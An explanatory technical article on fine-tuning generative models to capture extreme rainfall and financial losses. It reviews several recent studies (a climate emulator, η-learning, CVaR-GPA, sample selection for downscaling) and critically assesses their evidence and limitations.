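In weather and finance, the rare outcome is often an extreme value of a continuous quantity, such as daily rainfall or the loss on a portfolio. No clear line separates a wet day from an extreme one, so there is no label to condition on and no class to oversample. The fine-tuning data may contain no extreme examples. This is still easier to handle than a disease missing from the data, because moderately heavy rainfall gives some indication of how heavy the heaviest can be.

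### What a short record contains

Daily rainfall exceeds its 99.9th percentile about once in 1,000 days. If days are independent, the chance that a record contains at least one such day depends only on the record's length.

| Length of record | Expected days above the 99.9th percentile | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0.2 | 84% |
| 1 year | 0.4 | 69% |
| 10 years | 3.7 | 3% |
| 66 years | 24 | almost 0 |

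Heavy rain can last several days, so these days may come from even fewer separate storms.

Extreme values, like other rare outcomes, have little effect on the average loss. If a model's error on the most extreme 0.1 percent of days is ten times its error on the others, its average error is only 0.9 percent higher than if the error were the same on all days.

Some models also flatten extremes when data are plentiful. In *IPSL-AID*, Kingston, Boucher and colleagues (2026) trained two networks of almost equal size to add fine detail to coarse weather maps. One predicted the detailed map directly and was trained to minimize squared error. Many detailed maps are compatible with the same coarse map, and the squared error is lowest for their average, which usually has lower peaks than the individual maps. This network's 99.5th percentile of rainfall was 2.15 millimeters per hour, compared with 2.43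 in the data. The other network, a diffusion model, reached 2.45 because it generates one possible map instead of an average. Both trained on five years of global maps with about a million grid points each, so values at the 99.5th percentile were not scarce.

### A rainfall emulator fine-tuned on one history

Climate models simulate the physics of the atmosphere, but they take a lot of computing to run and often produce too little extreme rain. An emulator is a generative model that learns from their output and produces similar weather with less computing. *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari, 2026) tests whether a short fine-tuning run on past weather can correct an emulator's projections of extreme rain in a much warmer future.

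The emulator is a diffusion model pretrained on daily output from MPI-ESM1-2-LR, a climate model with grid cells about 200 kilometers wide. It takes the global average temperature and the day of the year, and generates a world map of rainfall, temperature, humidity and wind. Its training data included simulated futures with low and high emissions, so it could learn how the weather changes with warming. But the coarse climate model underestimates how often heavy rain falls, and the emulator reproduced this error.

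No observations of a warmer climate exist to check against, so Bouabid and colleagues used a better simulation, CESM-HR, in place of observations. Its cells are about 25 kilometers wide, and it represents heavy rain more realistically. They averaged its output onto the coarse grid and fine-tuned the emulator on a single simulated history from 1950 to 2015, because there is only one real history to train on.

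Fine-tuning took 2,500 steps at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, while pretraining took about 100,000 steps. The product of steps and learning rate, a rough measure of how far the weights can move, was therefore about 400 times smaller in fine-tuning. As in other short runs, the aim was to limit how much the model forgot, in this case about the response to warming.

Bouabid and colleagues used the ordinary loss but chose when to stop training by how well the emulator reproduced extreme rainfall. They tried three learning rates and eight run lengths, and compared the emulator's rainfall over land with CESM-HR's for the held-out years 2021 to 2025. They looked only at quantiles above the 99th percentile and scored underestimates and overestimates separately. Five years is far too short to judge the tail at a single place, but pooling all the land cells gives millions of values, though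 these aren't all independent because neighboring cells often share the same storm.

They then compared the emulator with ten CESM-HR simulations of 2080 to 2100 under high emissions. By then the simulated world is more than 3°C warmer than in the historical period, and the wettest day of the year is about 30 percent wetter. The emulator's distribution of daily rainfall over land matched CESM-HR's, including the upper tail. The coarse model and the emulator without fine-tuning both missed the heaviest events.

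Fine-tuning also improved the response to warming. In the tropics, the wettest day of the year intensified by 3 percent per degree in the coarse model, 7.7 percent in the fine-tuned emulator and 6.6 percent in CESM-HR. The emulator overshot CESM-HR by much less than the coarse model undershot it. Air holds about 6 to 7 percent more moisture per degree of warming. Bouabid and colleagues suggest that the emulator learned this kind of link between temperature and rain in pretraining, and that fine-tuning adjusted its strength without erasing it.

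### What the comparison can establish

The ten simulations of 21 years provide 210 years of reference weather, far more than any observed record of a single climate. That is enough to check fairly precisely whether the emulator's tail is right for CESM-HR's simulated climate, but not whether it is right for the real one, because CESM-HR is itself a model and produces more heavy rain than is observed. This excess made the test harder in one respect, since the emulator needed a larger correction than real data would have required, in the same direction. But the test used only one reference model, and another might respond to warming in a way that the emulator would miss.

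Fine-tuning also left some errors in place. The geographic pattern of change still came largely from the coarse model, so pretraining on a model that puts the strongest intensification in the wrong region will probably carry that mistake over. The emulator's maps were speckled, which made extremes at individual land cells up to 10 percent too high or too low. Before and after fine-tuning, the emulator occasionally generated rainfall beyond anything in its training data. Results for larger regions were more reliable.

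Bouabid and colleagues then fine-tuned the emulator on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The new emulator projected that ten-year rain events over land, meaning amounts that the wettest day of the year exceeded once in ten years on average in the late 19th century, will become twice as frequent at 2°C of warming. It projected that 50-year events will become four times as frequent at 3°C. These increases are at or above the upper end of the range from current climate models.

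The evidence for these projections is weaker than for the CESM-HR test. The emulator's tropical extremes intensified by 11.1 percent per degree, which agrees with the trend in ERA5. But the emulator was trained on ERA5, and Bouabid and colleagues note that historical rainfall is too noisy to estimate the trend precisely. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning may have made the emulator too sensitive. Their uncertainty ranges cover only random variation between generated samples, because the emulator learned from a single climate model.

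### η-learning

The rainfall emulator had 66 years of data to correct its tail. When the record is much shorter, a developer may still have some idea of how extremes are distributed, based on theory, a longer record of another kind or an assumption. *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (Chang and Sapsis, 2025) introduces a way to use this information in training.

The developer first chooses an observable, a single number that measures how extreme an outcome is, such as the highest rainfall anywhere on a map. The developer also supplies a reference distribution for this number. The loss is then

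L = average error on the examples + λ · average of |Q_model(q) − Q_ref(q)| over q from τ to 1,

where Q(q) is the q-quantile of the observable and τ is typically about 0.95 or higher. If the 99.5th percentile should be 180 but the model's is 120, the penalty at that point is 60. The KL divergence usually responds much less to errors in rare outcomes, and it can become infinite when a model gives them no probability at all.

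Training starts with the ordinary error alone and adds the penalty later, because the model's early ranking of days is unreliable and the penalty could push ordinary days to extreme values. η-learning therefore fine-tunes a model that already fits the common cases.

Chang and Sapsis tested the method on rainfall in part of the southern and central United States, where the task was again to add detail to coarse maps. They had 25 years of coarse maps but used only the first 180 days of detailed maps as training examples. They then compared the model's distribution of each day's highest rainfall with the true distribution over all 25 years. After ordinary training, the model missed the tail almost completely. After η-learning, its distribution closely followed the true one.

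The improvement applies to the days as a whole, not to each day. The average error per grid point rose by 8.1 percent, and by 9 to 10 percent on the days with the highest maxima. Some generated storms were in the wrong place, and one example showed an extreme storm on a day that had none. The penalty specifies how heavy the heaviest rain should be but not where or when it falls. Chang and Sapsis also trained 20 models on a simple problem with one hidden peak. All fitted the available data well but put the peak in very different places.

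They used the same network to correct a generative model. They first trained a flow-matching model on the 25 years of coarse maps and drew new coarse maps from it, and the η-trained network then added the detail. The resulting tail was close to the real one, while a flow-matching model trained directly on the 180 detailed maps produced too few extremes. That model's tail grew heavier with 2.5 and 10 years of detailed maps, but it fell off at the same rate as the real tail only with the full 25 years.

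This comparison favors η-learning because the true distribution of the maxima came from the same 25 years as the test data. It shows that a model can make good use of correct information about the tail, but in practice someone has to obtain that information.

### Moving samples with CVaR

A simple way to describe a tail is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss beyond a chosen quantile. Suppose an investor has 1,000 days of losses and the ten worst, in percent, are 3.1, 3.2, 3.4, 3.5, 3.8, 4.0, 4.4, 5.1, 6.5 and 13.0. The 99th percentile is about 3.1, and the 99 percent CVaR is the average of the ten, 5.0. If the worst loss had been 23 percent instead of 13, the 99th percentile would be the same, but the CVaR would be 6.0.

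Gamage, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, use CVaR to correct a model's samples without changing the model. Their method, CVaR-GPA, moves the samples step by step to reduce

F = D(samples, target) + λ·(CVaR of target − CVaR of samples)².

D is a version of the KL divergence that stays finite when the two sets do not overlap. The CVaR is computed from the samples' distances from the origin, so it measures how extreme the samples are, regardless of direction.

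1. Draw as many samples from the pretrained model as there are target observations.
2. Train a small network to find where the samples are too dense compared with the target, and move them away from there.
3. Compute the gap between the two CVaRs. If the samples' tail is too light, push the most extreme samples straight outward, and if it is too heavy, pull them inward.
4. Repeat until the samples almost stop moving.

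Movement in the second step often stops before the tail is right, because so few samples lie there. The third step continues as long as a gap remains. With the published settings, each round moves the most extreme samples by up to a fifth of that gap.

The method is meant for heavy-tailed data, in which the probability of larger values falls slowly. If the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x², the exponent 2 is called the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 2, doubling x cuts the probability to a quarter. For a normal distribution, going from three to six standard deviations cuts it by a factor of more than a million. Standard generators start from normally distributed noise and can stretch it only by a limited factor, so their output has light tails.

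Gamage and colleagues applied CVaR-GPA to seven generators, most of them designed for heavy tails. The targets were two artificial distributions, a Cauchy (tail index 1) and a funnel-shaped one, and two real datasets, monthly returns on 25 stock portfolios and daily flow at 64 gauges in the Ohio River basin. The table shows how many times smaller the errors became, averaged over the seven generators. The overall error covers the whole distribution, and the tail error covers the 95th to the 99.9th percentile.

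| Target | Observations | Overall error | Tail error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy distribution | 5,000 | 8.2 times smaller | 7.2 times smaller |
| Funnel | 5,000 | 25.9 times smaller | 14.7 times smaller |
| Stock portfolios | 1,182 | 18.9 times smaller | 16.1 times smaller |
| River flow | 7,305 | 9.5 times smaller | 5.4 times smaller |

The error fell in 55 of 56 comparisons, with the same settings throughout. Even the better generators improved. For example, a heavy-tailed diffusion model's estimate of how often river flow exceeds a high level was off by a factor of about 1.3 before the correction and about 1.1 after it.

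However, Gamage and colleagues measured these errors against the same observations that guided the samples, so exact copies of the observations would have scored zero. The results show that the method fits the tail of the observed data very well, but not that the corrected tail is closer to that of future returns or floods. A researcher could test this by correcting the samples with the first half of the river record and scoring them against the second.

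CVaR-GPA also adds no outside information. The generators had already trained on the same observations, so the penalty only gives more weight to the extremes among them. Because it pushes each sample further in that sample's existing direction, it can make an existing kind of market crash more severe but can't by itself produce a new kind.

### When the assumed tail is wrong

Chang and Sapsis replaced the true distribution of rainfall maxima with a hypothetical heavier one. The generated rainfall shifted toward the hypothetical distribution and became more extreme than the real data. They present the generated maps as scenarios consistent with an assumption, which could be useful for planning, and not as evidence that the storms will occur.

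They also varied the supplied tail in steps. Going from the lightest to the heaviest tail raised the average error by 20.6 percent, but a score for how well the spatial structure matched the real maps stayed between 0.941 and 0.947. A map with the wrong amount of rain can therefore look as realistic as one with the right amount, so inspecting the images won't reveal a bad assumption about the tail.

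A few observations often aren't enough to determine which tail is right. Suppose a portfolio loses more than 3 percent on one day in 100. If the tail follows a power law with an index of 3, it loses more than 6.5 percent on one day in 1,000. With an index of 2, that threshold is 9.5 percent. For one day in 10,000, the two thresholds are 14 and 30 percent. A model fine-tuned to match either tail would generate ordinary days equally well.

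CVaR-GPA does not require assuming a tail index, but it estimates the tail from very little data. Gamage and colleagues set the CVaR level so that only about three observations lie beyond the quantile, whatever the sample size. On the Cauchy target, this reduced one generator's tail error from 4.24 to 0.06, while levels with 250 or 750 observations beyond the quantile reduced it only to about 0.3. But the scoring used the same 5,000 observations, so matching the three largest improves the score even if they were unusual. On the river data, three of the 7,305 days determine the target, and all three could come from one flood.

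Gamage and colleagues prove that the error in estimating the CVaR does not grow with the number of variables, such as gauges or portfolios. Their bound contains the factor 1/(1 − α), where α is the CVaR level. If three of N observations lie beyond the quantile, this factor is N/3, so the bound grows with the sample size and guarantees little. The bound doesn't cover the Cauchy distribution, because the true average of that distribution's tail is infinite.

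For both methods, a developer can repeat the fine-tuning with several plausible tails and report how much the results differ. Chang and Sapsis suggest training against a whole set of plausible distributions, but they have not yet done so.

### Choosing which conditions to simulate

Sometimes a developer can produce a little more data. For detailed weather maps, computing time limits how much. Marey, Lu and colleagues (2026) needed five days on 480 processor cores to simulate one month of weather around Montreal and Ottawa at one-kilometer resolution. In *Less is more*, they measured which months were worth simulating in order to predict such maps from existing coarse data, especially during extreme heat.

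They trained the same network on 24 different selections of one to eight months and tested it on months it had not seen. For each test month, they calculated a distance d between its average temperature and humidity and those of the training data, in standard deviations of the training data. The average temperature error, in degrees Celsius, followed

error = 0.83 + 2.95·d.

Distance accounted for 90 percent of the variation in error, and the number of training months for 7 percent. Adding a second July to a model trained on one July left its error on a January at about 26.6 degrees. Adding two Mays to the two Julys cut that error to 14.3 degrees. The test months represent only eight distinct climates, and the formula was least reliable for the coldest.

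Developers can calculate the distance from coarse data before running any simulation and use it to choose months that span the conditions they care about. But the distance is based on monthly averages, so it reveals little about the hottest hours within a month. When Marey and colleagues adapted the model to Vancouver, 11 days of local simulation lowered the temperature error from 3.8 to 1.3 degrees. Most of the remaining error came from the hottest hours, which a month of ordinary weather does not contain.

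The best way to select samples for fine-tuning was different. Choosing the samples that brought the training average closest to the target gave the worst overall error. A few dozen new samples can shift the average of hundreds of old ones only if they are extreme, so this method selected unusual cases and the model became worse on ordinary ones. Spreading the samples across the target's conditions gave the lowest overall error. With the fewest new samples, however, the first method led to better predictions of extremes, so a developer who cares only about the tail might accept a higher overall error.

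These results come from a network that predicts one map for each input. A generative model also learns how common each condition is, so deliberately added heat waves would need lower weights. It may also need more data. Marey and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on the same eight months, and it did not converge to physically valid maps.
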